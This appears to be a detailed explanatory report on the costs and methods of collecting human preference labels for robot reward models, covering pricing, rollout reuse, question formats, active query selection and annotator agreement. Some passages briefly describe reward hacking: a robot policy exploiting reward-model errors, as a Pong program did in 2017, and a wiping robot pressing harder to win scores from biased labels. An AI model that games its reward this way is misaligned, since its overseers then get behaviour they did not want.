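Some rejected work can be salvaged. In *对话Maxinsights*, a November 2026 interview by 钛媒体, Yuan Yuguang, founder of the data company Maxinsights, says it is hard to state a rejection rate because his company reprocesses weak recordings. An annotation company could similarly send a doubtful pair to another annotator, which would raise k but avoid discarding the rollouts.

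The robot maker also pays the supplier's margin. A supplier that keeps 30% of its selling price would charge $2.23 for a label that costs $1.56 to produce. If it sold through a second company that also kept 30%, the robot maker would pay $3.19, about twice the production cost.

### Reusing rollouts

The 50 rollouts in the example make 1,225 distinct pairs, and the laboratory pays to record the rollouts only once. The more pairs it judges, the less robot time adds to the cost of each label. All other assumptions in the table stay the same.

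| Pairs judged | Recording cost per usable label | Judging cost per usable label | Total | Recording share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (each rollout used once) | $2.50 | $0.94 | $3.44 | 73% |
| 100 | $0.63 | $0.94 | $1.56 | 40% |
| 300 | $0.21 | $0.94 | $1.15 | 18% |
| 1,225 (every pair) | $0.05 | $0.94 | $0.99 | 5% |

The laboratory would pay about $2,400 for 700 usable labels, the number per task in the 2017 simulated experiments, if it recorded two new rollouts for every pair. Reusing the same 50 rollouts would lower the total to about $700. Most of the saving comes from the first additional pairs. Going from 25 pairs to 100 lowers the cost of a label by $1.88, while going from 300 to 1,225 lowers it by only 16 cents.

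The reward model also learns less from the later labels. Using merge sort, a standard sorting method, a perfectly consistent annotator could rank 50 rollouts from worst to best with at most 237 comparisons, and that ranking would determine the answers to the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 988. Real annotators make mistakes, so some repetition is useful, but 1,225 labels from 50 rollouts are much less informative than 1,225 labels from 1,000 rollouts.

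The saving shrinks further when the policy changes. Suppose a robot is learning to fold a shirt and usually fails to pick it up in the first 50 rollouts. The reward model learns from pairs of these rollouts that grasping the shirt is better than missing it. After some training the robot grasps the shirt every time, and the reward model now has to distinguish straight sleeves from crooked ones. Judging more of the old rollouts won't help, because they contain almost no folded sleeves. The reward model's scores for folding will be unreliable, and the policy can learn to exploit the errors, as the Pong program did in 2017 when people stopped supplying labels.

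Old rollouts stay useful a little longer if annotators compare them with new ones. These comparisons can confirm that the robot has improved, but once annotators choose the new rollout nearly every time, each answer is predictable and adds very little information.

The laboratory therefore has to pay for recording again after each substantial change. Suppose it wants 500 judged pairs. Collecting them all from one set of 50 rollouts would cost $425, or $1.06 per usable label. If it instead collects five batches of 100 pairs, updating the policy between batches and recording 50 new rollouts for each batch, the total is $625, or $1.56 per usable label. The extra $200 is probably worth spending, because the later labels describe the robot's current behavior.

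### Prices charged to robot makers

Sellers of robot data usually charge by the hour, not by the judgment. A company executive quoted on the website of the Fujian Provincial Government (2026) says that high-quality training data is "already priced by the hour." Every amount in the table is for demonstrations, or for training data that consists mainly of demonstrations, and none is a price for preference labels. Dollar conversions use a rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

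| What the figure covers | Amount per hour | In US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price:** training data from Encord, United States | Up to $1,000 | Up to $1,000 | Miami Herald |
| **Price:** teleoperated robot data, China | 500–1,000 yuan | $74–147 | 易 |
| **Price:** data recorded with portable equipment and no robot, China | 100–300 yuan | $15–44 | 易 |
| **Cost:** capturing footage, China | About 100 yuan | $15 | EconoTimes |
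| **Cost:** preparing footage for training, China | 500–700 yuan | $74–103 | EconoTimes |
| **Estimated cost:** teleoperated data at a busy station, wages and robot only | 740–890 yuan | $109–131 | *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* |
| **Estimated cost:** the same at a facility's average output | 3,990–4,800 yuan | $587–706 | *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* |

Encord's $1,000 is a maximum, so most clients may pay less. That maximum is still about seven times the top Chinese price for teleoperated data. Higher wages explain part of the gap, and Encord also has to pay for its replica home and replica server rack.

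As a rough check on the worked example, fifty one-minute recordings would cost between $61 and $123 at the Chinese teleoperation price, compared with the $50 assumed above. At Encord's maximum price they would cost $833, and with 100 judged pairs each usable label would cost $11.35. A laboratory wouldn't normally buy its rollouts this way, because it needs recordings of its own policy and these companies sell recordings of people steering robots. Still, the example's $1.56 per usable label appears to be toward the low end.

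The last two rows of the table come from an attempt to work out what an hour of teleoperated data costs to make. AgiBot, a robot maker with a large data center in Shanghai, reports its output in clips, and its public dataset has about 336 clips per hour. A reporter saw one station at the center record about 200 clips in a day, which is about 36 minutes of data at that rate. The center reportedly recorded a million clips in nine months, which is only 6.6 minutes per robot per day if it had a hundred robots throughout.

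One hour of data takes 1.7 days of a robot's time at the faster rate and 9.1 days at the slower rate. At the faster rate, each hour of data costs 473 yuan in robot depreciation and 265 to 416 yuan in collector's wages. At the slower rate, it costs 2,555 yuan in depreciation and 1,431 to 2,244 yuan in wages. These figures exclude premises, annotation and inspection. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* concludes that China's data centers may be selling below cost and that selling robots to them is the safer business.

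The high estimate may be too high because it depends on the million clips being nearly everything the center recorded. The newsletter acknowledges that a larger private collection would lower the cost. The low estimate comes from one station on one day. Even so, idle time clearly has a large effect on cost, and a laboratory that assumes its robot works all day will probably budget too little for labels.

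### Capture and preparation

Video of people's hands costs more to prepare for training than to film. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). On those figures, preparation makes up 83% to 88% of the total cost.

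That money can pay for the kind of processing Yuan describes at his company, Maxinsights, which tracks hands to within millimeters, describes the actions in words, and indexes each video by what it shows. People then help check the quality. Other clients ask for a three-dimensional reconstruction of the hands, which 易 lists as an extra processing step. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* links the growth of this kind of data to rising demand for computing infrastructure.

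Suppliers can shift some of the capture cost onto the people who film. People who film for Mifeng rent their cameras for about 39 yuan a day outside promotional periods and earn a base rate of 20 yuan per approved hour. Without a bonus, they need about two approved hours a day to cover the rent.

The expert's figures for capture and preparation add up to 600 to 800 yuan an hour, but 易 found robot-free data selling for 100 to 300. Some suppliers may be selling at a loss. More likely, the cheaper data has had less processing, or the supplier can sell the same hour several times.

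Preference data needs less preparation. A robot already records the positions of its own joints, so nobody has to reconstruct them from video. Preparation mostly means cutting the recordings to length, lining up the camera views and loading the pairs into a program for annotators. The expensive human step is judging the pairs. Multiplying the cost of a rollout by six or eight would therefore overstate the cost of preparation, although software that does some of the judging would change the calculation again.

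### Filming by hand compared with teleoperation

*EgoLoAF* (Zeng, Dai et al., 2026) measured the work needed to collect demonstrations by hand and by teleoperation. For each of four tasks, one person wearing an iPhone on their chest recorded 150 demonstrations of the task done by hand. Two people then teleoperated a Unitree G1 humanoid until they had the same number of video frames. The work totals include setup, failed attempts and resets, but not annotation or review.

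| Task | Person-hours by hand | Person-hours by teleoperation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pack of tissues in a box | 0.50 | 1.17 | 2.3 |
| Squat and put the pack in a low bin | 0.63 | 2.00 | 3.2 |
| Put two plush toys in a tray | 0.71 | 1.83 | 2.6 |
| Walk to a cabinet, put the pack inside and close the doors | 1.04 | 8.33 | 8.0 |

The ratio of teleoperation labor to filming labor averages 4.03. Staffing doubles the ratio, because teleoperation needed two people and filming needed one. In elapsed time, the tissue box task took 35 minutes by teleoperation and 30 by hand. The cabinet task took four times as long by teleoperation, partly because someone had to return the humanoid to its starting position after every walk. At the $20 wage assumed earlier, labor for all four tasks would cost about $58 by hand and $267 by teleoperation, excluding the cost of the robot.

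Teleoperation took about four times the effort but produced a noticeably better robot when both groups of policies received information about where the hands were relative to the objects. Zeng and colleagues found that, with this information, the policies trained on teleoperated data scored 86.3 out of 100 for task progress, compared with 73.1 for those trained on hand-filmed data. Without it, the policies trained on teleoperated data scored 74.4.

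In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also found limits to hand-filmed data. They tested four methods that learn from human videos plus a fixed number of robot demonstrations, mainly in simulated copies of real scenes. Adding the human videos consistently helped a robot arm put a mug on a plate, but often made it worse at fitting a toy donut onto a peg. The best method succeeded 82% of the time with the mug and 35% with the peg. Buyers who need precise work will probably have to keep paying for robot time.

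A video of a person can't replace a rollout in the cost formula, because it doesn't show what the robot's policy does. The EgoLoAF figures are still useful for budgeting labels, because they show that the number of people beside the robot affects the cost, and that a task that takes the robot across a room can cost several times as much to repeat as one at a table.

### Why custom data is hard to resell

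A supplier who can sell the same hour of footage to several buyers can charge each of them less than the footage cost to make. Custom orders often prevent such resale. EconoTimes, citing ChinaTalk, reports that buyers may specify the lighting, background and movements, and that exclusive intellectual-property terms may stop the supplier from offering the recordings to anyone else.

Suppose an hour of data costs 700 yuan to capture and prepare, which is near the middle of the expert's range. An exclusive buyer would have to pay at least that much for the supplier to break even. If four customers could share the data, 175 yuan each would be enough, which is within the range 易 reports for robot-free data.

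Maxinsights may be selling some of its video more than once. It forecasts about $250 million in annual recurring revenue for 2026 and holds nearly two million hours of video, which works out to about $125 per hour held, several times the Chinese market price. Either it resells some hours or its customers pay much more for careful processing, and the published figures don't show which.

Exclusivity should raise prices, but ChinaTalk describes suppliers as having limited bargaining power, and a manager in the business told 易 that competitors can easily copy the work of organizing people to film. Ordinary housework videos may face a price war as supply grows, while footage from rare settings and recordings that include touch could sell for more. A supplier with one large customer may accept a thin margin, or a loss, to keep the order.

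Robot recordings are also specific to the robot that made them. Xiao and colleagues say that one obstacle to collecting robot data at scale is the difficulty of combining data from different robots, controls and types of action. For example, a company whose robot has five-fingered hands can't directly copy the movements of a two-fingered gripper.

Preference labels are probably even harder to resell. The rollouts come from one customer's policy at one stage of its training, and the annotators follow that customer's rules about what counts as better. A rival's robot may never make the same mistakes. The rival might find some use for broad judgments, such as whether a cup fell over, but it would have little reason to pay full price for them. The original customer therefore has to pay nearly the whole cost, and its best chance of getting more value from old labels is to keep them for its next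 robot, along with the videos and the annotators' instructions.

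## Which questions get the most from an annotator's time?

In the worked example, annotators' pay accounted for $75 of the batch's $125 cost. A laboratory can get more for that money by changing what it asks about each recording or choosing more carefully which recordings to ask about.

Researchers measure the information in an answer in bits. A choice between two rollouts has two possible outcomes and carries at most one bit. A score from 0 to 9 has ten possible outcomes and can carry up to 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10), and a ranking of five rollouts has 120 and can carry up to 6.9. Real answers carry less, since an annotator who can't tell a 6 from a 7 adds no information by choosing between them, and one who gives the same rollout a 6 one day and an 8 the next adds an error that the reward model may learn. Questions with more possible answers also take longer and leave more room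 for inconsistency. To rank five rollouts, an annotator has to watch all five and remember the first while watching the last.

### Several judgments about one pair

An annotator has to watch both rollouts before answering any question about them, so a second question about the same pair takes less time than the first. Torne and colleagues used this when they tested separate preferences for each criterion on four tasks with a real robot arm. Annotators watched two full rollouts side by side in a web browser, then chose the better one on each criterion or called the two equivalent. The researchers dropped the "equivalent" answers before training.

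In the toast task, the robot moves a piece of toast from a tray to a plate, ideally with a spatula. In one rollout, it may use its gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator can easily say which rollout was more hygienic and which plated the toast better, without weighing hygiene against plating.

Annotators wrote their own criteria for this task, but they mostly chose the same few and worded them slightly differently. They compared 295 pairs and gave over 1,477 labels, about five per pair, under 41 different names. Torne and colleagues sort these names, many of them synonyms, into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up between 283 and 288 times, so annotators apparently judged nearly every pair on all three.

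For the other three tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance, according to the paper's appendix. The appendix also describes annotators writing their own criteria for folding shorts, so this isn't entirely clear. The experiments are therefore better evidence for asking annotators about several criteria than for letting them choose the criteria. Letting annotators choose could still help as a robot improves, since early labels for the shorts mostly concerned whether each fold happened at all, and later ones concerned wrinkles and alignment.

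Collecting labels this way was about 1.85 times as fast per label as asking for one overall preference. If this figure describes five labels per pair and every answer takes equally long, watching a pair takes about 1.35 times as long as giving one answer, and an annotator who gives five labels spends 2.7 times as long on the pair as one who gives a single label. On the same assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the first few extra questions, because ten labels per pair would raise the speedup only to about 2.1 and no number of criteria could raise it above 2.35.

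The resulting policies were much better. The table gives success rates on the real robot, with 20 test rollouts per method on each task.

| Training method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations and successful rollouts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
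| One overall preference, similar number of labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Several criteria per pair | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The 38-point lead over the next best method is a lead over imitation, which uses no preferences at all. The third row is the fairer test of the question format. For the toast task, the researchers collected 1,492 overall preferences, each on its own pair, which should have taken far longer than 1,477 labels on 295 pairs. The robot still plated the toast in only 10% of tests, against 70% with several criteria. (For the shorts they stopped at 1,336 overall preferences because matching the full number would have cost too much.)

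The cube task somewhat exaggerates the method's advantage because it is designed to test whether a user can tell the trained robot which of three bowls to use, which an overall preference cannot express. Excluding that task reduces the lead over imitation from 38 points to 33. In a simulated task of putting two objects in the right boxes, preferences on several criteria gave 84% success and a similar number of overall preferences gave 79%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

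Torne and colleagues don't say how many annotators took part. They credit three of the paper's four authors with work on the real-robot experiments, including preference collection, so the annotators may have been the researchers themselves. The researchers would know what a useful criterion looks like because they designed the method. Hired annotators might need training to do as well.

Older work gives that concern some support. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combined comparisons with questions about particular features of the robot's behavior, and the robot learned the reward faster than from comparisons alone, especially when people were fully aware of what they wanted. An annotator who has never thought about how a robot should plate toast may give five unreliable answers instead of one.

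Bıyık describes other ways to get more from each viewing. His group added an "about equal" button, which made the questions easier and the learning more efficient, and later let people show how strongly they preferred one option. They also let people correct the robot in ordinary language, such as by asking for larger slices of a dessert. These corrections were almost twice as fast as pairwise comparison in elapsed time, because people watched only one rollout and could choose which aspect to mention.

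### Marking progress within a rollout

Progress labels show where a rollout went wrong, but giving every moment a numerical score is slow. Two companies have tested simpler marks.

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company LimX Dynamics, has annotators say whether the robot advanced the task, set it back or did neither in each short stretch of video. Five annotators labeled recordings of a two-armed robot folding towels this way and also by marking where each subtask began and ended. In an eight-hour shift, they completed 250 samples with the three options (1.9 minutes per sample) and 100 with subtask boundaries (4.8 minutes per sample). At the $15 an hour assumed earlier, a sample would cost 48 cents instead of $1.20.

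Mao and colleagues don't say what they count as a sample. If a sample is one complete towel-folding episode, which lasts about 74 seconds on average, one person could label all 972 episodes in about four shifts with the faster format and ten with the slower one. If a sample is a shorter stretch, the work would take much longer, but the ratio between the two formats' labeling times would be the same.

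The simple question gives annotators only three options, none of which lets them mark a setback as necessary. In one recording, the robot disturbs the edge of the towel to prepare for the last fold. Mao and colleagues describe this movement as necessary, but the correct label is "set back" because the towel briefly looks less folded. Their training method gives such moments little or no weight, which could discourage a movement that the robot needs.

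Cao, Zheng and colleagues at Nvidia compared four formats in *Grana* (2026). They gave 100 recordings to 12 annotators, and two reviewers together checked each annotation. An "accepted" annotation followed the written protocol without needing revision, but its marks were not necessarily correct. The last column of the table divides the time by the acceptance rate, which assumes that the rest of the annotations were discarded.

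| What annotators marked | Minutes per minute of video | Accepted | Minutes per accepted minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% | 3.4 |
| Subtask boundaries and poor execution | 1.5 | 90% | 1.7 |
| Poor execution only | 1.4 | 90% | 1.6 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 1.1 | 96% | 1.1 |

Numerical scores took annotators about twice as long as the combined format. Marking subtasks in addition to poor execution added only 0.1 minutes, probably because the annotator was already watching the video, as with the extra questions about toast.

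Marking subtask boundaries was the slower format in the LimX study and the fastest in the Nvidia study. The towel task may explain some of the difference, because it has eight stages and annotators had to find a boundary about every nine seconds. One of Nvidia's longer tasks, assembling a model airplane, spreads nine subtasks over three to five minutes. Nvidia's annotators also needed to mark only the poor stretches. Before choosing a format, a laboratory could time a few people on a dozen recordings to see which is faster for its own task.

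#### What subtask marks miss

Subtask boundaries record when each part of the job was finished, but not what happened in between. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with the airplane. The robot has finished six of the nine subtasks and is inserting a screw, the seventh. About 8 seconds in, it drops the screw. It then picks up a drill, holds it over the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. It recovers the screw after about 27 seconds and finishes the insertion after 37.

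Suppose the only marks are at the start and end of the insertion, and software fills in steady progress between them. At 20 seconds, the robot gets credit for more than half of the insertion, although the screw isn't in its gripper. A policy that learns from this curve would be rewarded for moving a drill over an empty hole. If annotators mark only the poor execution, the curve drops to zero when the screw falls, which erases the credit for the six subtasks the robot completed. With both kinds of mark, progress on the screw returns to zero, the robot keeps its credit for the other six subtasks, and the curve rises again only when the robot recovers the screw.

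A rollout with no mistakes gives the same curve whether annotators label only the boundaries or add the fuller marks. A company could therefore save annotators' time by asking for boundaries alone on recordings it already knows have no mistakes, and for the fuller marks on the rest.

Some of the work also moves from annotators to engineers. To turn the marks into a curve, Cao and colleagues had to decide how fast progress should rise during good and poor execution (they chose a ratio of 20 to 1) and how much progress a robot can make before a failure. For the screw, they set these values by studying more than 20 trials, including some with deliberate failures. Every new task may need some similar tuning.

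The marks seem to carry useful information. When Cao and colleagues retrained an existing reward model on them, it scored the better of two moments higher 84% of the time on the airplane task, up from 64% with its original kind of training signal. But the test used only 12 low-quality moments per task.

### How many judgments does a fine task need?

Peeling a potato with a knife has no clear point of success, because a peel can be slightly too thick or break off early. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, first collected teleoperated demonstrations of 50 single strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. The resulting policy already peeled cucumbers reliably. They then used one expert's judgments to improve it on apples and potatoes.

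The expert graded the demonstrations, not rollouts by the robot's own policy, and did so one at a time. The grades are therefore ratings rather than preference labels in the sense used here, although Lin and colleagues call them preferences. The expert gave each stroke an overall score from 0 to 9, and each score had a description, such as "short, thick" for 4 and "long, thin" for 9. The expert also labeled the thickness of the peel twice per second, using six categories.

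That makes 350 overall scores for the two foods. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of thickness labels, but a cucumber stroke took 46 seconds on average. If apple and potato strokes took about as long, the expert labeled roughly 32,000 half-second segments. This is less work than it sounds, because the strokes would total about four and a half hours of video and neighboring segments often look alike. Nvidia's annotators needed 2.6 minutes per minute of video to give numerical scores. At that rate, one person would finish in about 12 hours.

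Lin and colleagues also tried coarser versions of the feedback.

| Feedback used to improve the policy | Success on apples | Success on potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| Fine grades at every step | 100% | 100% |
| Good or bad at every step | 0% | 0% |
| One fine grade for every 60 steps (6 seconds) | 0% | 20% |
| One fine grade for the whole stroke | 40% | 0% |

The robot did worse with every coarser version than with no feedback. Using the overall scores alone had a similar effect, with 0% success on apples and 60% on potatoes. For this task, then, saving the expert's time with simpler labels does not seem worthwhile.

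However, each percentage comes from only five trials, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. Lin and colleagues also used only one training method, and another might have worked better with coarse labels. Only one expert graded the peels, so the experiment can't show whether a second cook would have graded them the same way.

### Choosing which pair to show

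In the worked example, the laboratory pays people to judge only 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs. The simplest approach is to pick those 100 at random, but many answers are predictable. In active query selection, a program instead looks for the pair whose answer would provide the most information.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential early method for choosing questions in robotics. The program keeps a large set of possible reward functions, weighted by how plausible each one is. It then creates two behaviors for a person to compare, chosen so that the answer should rule out as many of these functions as possible, an approach called volume removal. In a driving simulation, it learned what people wanted faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

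Volume removal can choose questions that people can't answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that reaches for a plate. The robot has only a range for the person's preferred speed, 0 to 10 meters per second. To cut the possibilities in half, it asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Nobody can see the difference, so the answer is close to a coin toss. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same behavior twice gets the best possible score under volume removal, even though the answer provides no information.

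They propose choosing the pair with the highest information gain instead:

Information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the reward functions that the program considers possible. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the program can't predict the answer. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, H equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

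Suppose a robot is learning to carry a full mug. It assigns equal probability to its user caring mainly about speed and caring mainly about steadiness. It can show the user one of four pairs.

| Pair | Chance that a speed-minded user picks A | Chance that a steadiness-minded user picks A | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B look nearly identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
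| A is slightly faster, B slightly steadier | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| A is much faster, B much steadier | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| A carries the mug well, B drops it | 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 0 bits |

For the third pair, the program assigns A and B equal probability, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Either user would be 90% sure of the answer, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, about 18 times the gain from the second pair. Volume removal can't distinguish between the first three pairs. The last pair is the easiest to answer but provides no information, because both users would give the same answer.

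The same calculation also determines when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, which can reflect the time it takes to answer, and stop when even the best question would gain less information than its penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits. If the user picks the faster carry, the robot becomes 90% sure that speed matters most, and a second question of the same kind would gain 0.21 bits. If the user picks speed again, the robot is almost 99% sure, and a third question would gain only 0.03 bits, so the robot should stop.

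Bıyık, who helped develop information gain, credits it with a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over earlier methods such as volume removal. A laboratory shouldn't expect its costs to fall tenfold, because the robot still has to record the same rollouts. If better selection let the laboratory in the worked example learn as much from 50 pairs as from 100, the batch would cost $87.50 instead of $125, a saving of 30%.

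The annotator also has to wait while the program computes which pair to show next. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) select several pairs at once in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. This would suit companies that send work to annotators abroad, since they could send a file of pairs and update the reward model when the answers came back. The program has to avoid filling the batch with near-copies of the same question.

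Other selection rules have different aims. The software library *APReL* (2021) includes one that looks for the best behavior without learning the whole reward function, which may be enough for a robot that has only one job. *SPEAR* (2026) predicts whether the annotator will be able to answer and skips pairs that are too alike. However, its annotator is a vision-language model, a program that takes in images and text, rather than a person.

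#### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A robot that has already seen demonstrations can use them to decide what to ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people can't attend to everything while they demonstrate a task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from other people. Standard methods treat the careless part of the demonstration as evidence of what the person wants, then use their first questions to undo the mistake.

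Merker and colleagues' program keeps what it learned about the qualities the person demonstrated well and discards what it learned about the ones the person neglected. It also assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, don't matter. Selecting questions by information gain then favors the neglected qualities, because those are the most uncertain. In simulation, this raised performance over standard active selection by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting.

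In a test of the program, 12 people each answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, the program also displayed which quality its estimates were uncertain about, with a request to focus on that quality. Choosing better questions and adding this explanation each improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. With the explanation, people found the questions easier and reported a lower workload.

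But they did not clearly prefer it. One participant liked balancing the different qualities without being told where to look, and another wasn't sure how much weight to give the named quality against the others. A related problem appeared in simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one quality. Explanations helped at first, but performance fell as the questions went on, because answers about distance from people don't show how to trade that distance against keeping the cup upright. Separate preferences for each criterion leave the same gap. Labels for hygiene and speed don't show how much speed people would give up for cleaner toast, so somebody still has to choose the balance when the robot runs.

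The test was also easier than real use in two ways. Merker and colleagues told the program which quality the demonstrations had neglected, so a wrong diagnosis couldn't affect the results. They also told participants what the robot should achieve, so the study measured how well people can apply a given goal rather than express their own.

Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated robots because a physical robot carrying out the most informative movements could hurt someone. A safety filter would prevent that, but it would also keep annotators from seeing bad behavior, and a reward model trained only on acceptable behavior tends to overrate behavior that people reject. A laboratory can avoid the danger by choosing only among rollouts it has already recorded, but the most informative pair may not be among them.

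## How far do annotators agree, and does expertise help?

A laboratory can check how reliable its labels are by having two annotators label the same items and counting how often they agree.

The share of items that both annotators label the same way is the raw agreement. Some of it is luck, because two people who tossed coins instead of watching the videos would still agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

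kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of rollouts and agree on 80. Each picks the left-hand video half the time. By chance, both would pick left on 25% of pairs and both would pick right on another 25%, so p_e is 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

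The same 80% agreement can be a much worse result when annotators mark rollouts as successes or failures. If the robot rarely fails and two annotators each mark 90 of 100 rollouts as successes, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. Each annotator has marked ten failures, with none in common. A raw agreement figure therefore means little unless the laboratory also reports how often annotators used each label.

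### Error, ambiguity and taste

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the question was unclear or because they want different things. Asking more people helps only with the mistakes. For example, an annotator who looks away as the robot bumps a cup will choose wrongly, but another will probably see it.

Adding more annotators does not make an unclear question clearer. All 12 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed named either safety or efficiency as their top criterion, so when one rollout is faster and the other safer, two careful annotators could give opposite answers to "which is better?" Asking separate questions, as Torne and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

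Annotators' tastes can differ even when the question is clear. Suppose half of a robot's users want it to move quickly, half want it to move gently, and each answers according to taste 95% of the time. When they compare a fast motion with a gentle one, two users picked at random agree only half the time, for a kappa of 0. But if one user judges the same pair twice, the answers match 90.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.81. A laboratory that never repeated a question to the same person might mistake this difference in taste for carelessness.

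Pooling those users' labels would also distort the reward model. Quick rollouts would win half the comparisons, so the model would score quick and gentle rollouts equally, although nobody is indifferent between them. The laboratory would do better to learn a separate reward for each user, or to let each user set the balance between speed and gentleness.

Some of the inconsistency in annotators' labels probably comes from the display they use rather than from their taste. In a second study, Lyu and colleagues had 42 people each compare 105 pairs of videos of a simulated robot arm. Some used an ordinary side-by-side display. Others used one that highlighted unusual features of each rollout, picked out the matching video frames and monitored the annotator's consistency. People with the second display labeled more consistently but took longer. They also reported noticing more details and settling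 on criteria more easily.

### What a majority vote buys

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. The benefit depends heavily on how accurate each annotator is.

| Chance that one annotator is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
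| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

The bottom row describes pairs that most people misjudge, such as two rollouts in which the worse one looks smoother on video, so voting makes their labels less accurate.

Three annotators can provide more information by judging different pairs than by voting on the same one. At 80% accuracy, one answer carries about 0.28 bits if either option is equally likely to be the better one. Three answers about three different pairs carry 0.83 bits in total, while three about the same pair carry about 0.59. A laboratory with plenty of unjudged pairs will therefore usually teach its reward model more by having annotators judge different pairs. It still needs some repeated pairs to measure agreement, and a set of carefully checked labels to test the reward model on.

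Majority voting helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the camera hides a collision in 10% of pairs, so everyone gets those wrong, and each annotator is right on 88.9% of the rest. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, instead of the 89.6% expected if their mistakes were independent. No number of annotators can raise this above 90%, so a second camera would help more than a fourth annotator.

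High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when all the annotators watched the same video. Two annotators who are each 80% accurate have a kappa of 0.36 if their mistakes are independent. The collisions hidden from both annotators lead them to make some of the same mistakes, which raises their kappa to 0.64.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Random labeling mistakes mostly shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. If rollout A's true score is 2 points higher than rollout B's, careful annotators should choose A 88% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, A wins only 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 point. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect a small difference as it would with perfect labels.

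A single mistake can also have a large effect if the reward model is confident. If the model gives A a 99% chance and the annotator clicks B by accident, the penalty is 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a click on A. Training may then distort other scores to fit that one mistake. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the penalty for the mistake to 2.8.

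Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose annotators watch videos of two robots wiping a table and always prefer the faster one, but can't see that it presses hard enough to scratch the table. The reward model learns to score hard, fast wiping highly, and more labels reinforce the error. The policy then presses harder because that earns a higher score.

Most experiments on label errors use simulated judges. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, includes judges that choose the wrong clip at random, call ties, skip pairs or give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. A judge that favors endings is closer to a biased human annotator than one that errs at random, though it still applies its rule perfectly.

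Metcalf and colleagues collected labels from real crowd workers, and these led to worse final policies than programmed labels did. Mistakes may explain only part of the difference, since the crowd may also have had different tastes. A laboratory has the same difficulty telling mistakes from differences in taste in its own annotators' labels.

### Surgeons and crowds rating the same videos

There is much more evidence from surgery than from robot training on how experts and lay people judge the same recordings. In robotic surgery, a surgeon steers the instruments from a console, so the raters in these studies judged human operators rather than a learned policy. They also scored one video at a time instead of comparing two.

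*Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) compared ratings by seven experienced robotic surgeons with ratings by workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both groups watched 12 surgeons, from trainees to faculty, each close a pig's bladder. The raters scored each surgeon from 1 to 5 on five skills, such as depth perception and control of force, for a total between 5 and 25.

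The crowd delivered 600 ratings in under five hours, while the seven surgeons, who were unpaid, took 14 days. Holst and colleagues paid 75 cents for each crowd rating, including 113 they discarded because the worker failed an attention check or couldn't tell which of two sample videos showed the more skillful surgeon. Each usable crowd rating therefore cost about 92 cents, before any fee to Amazon.

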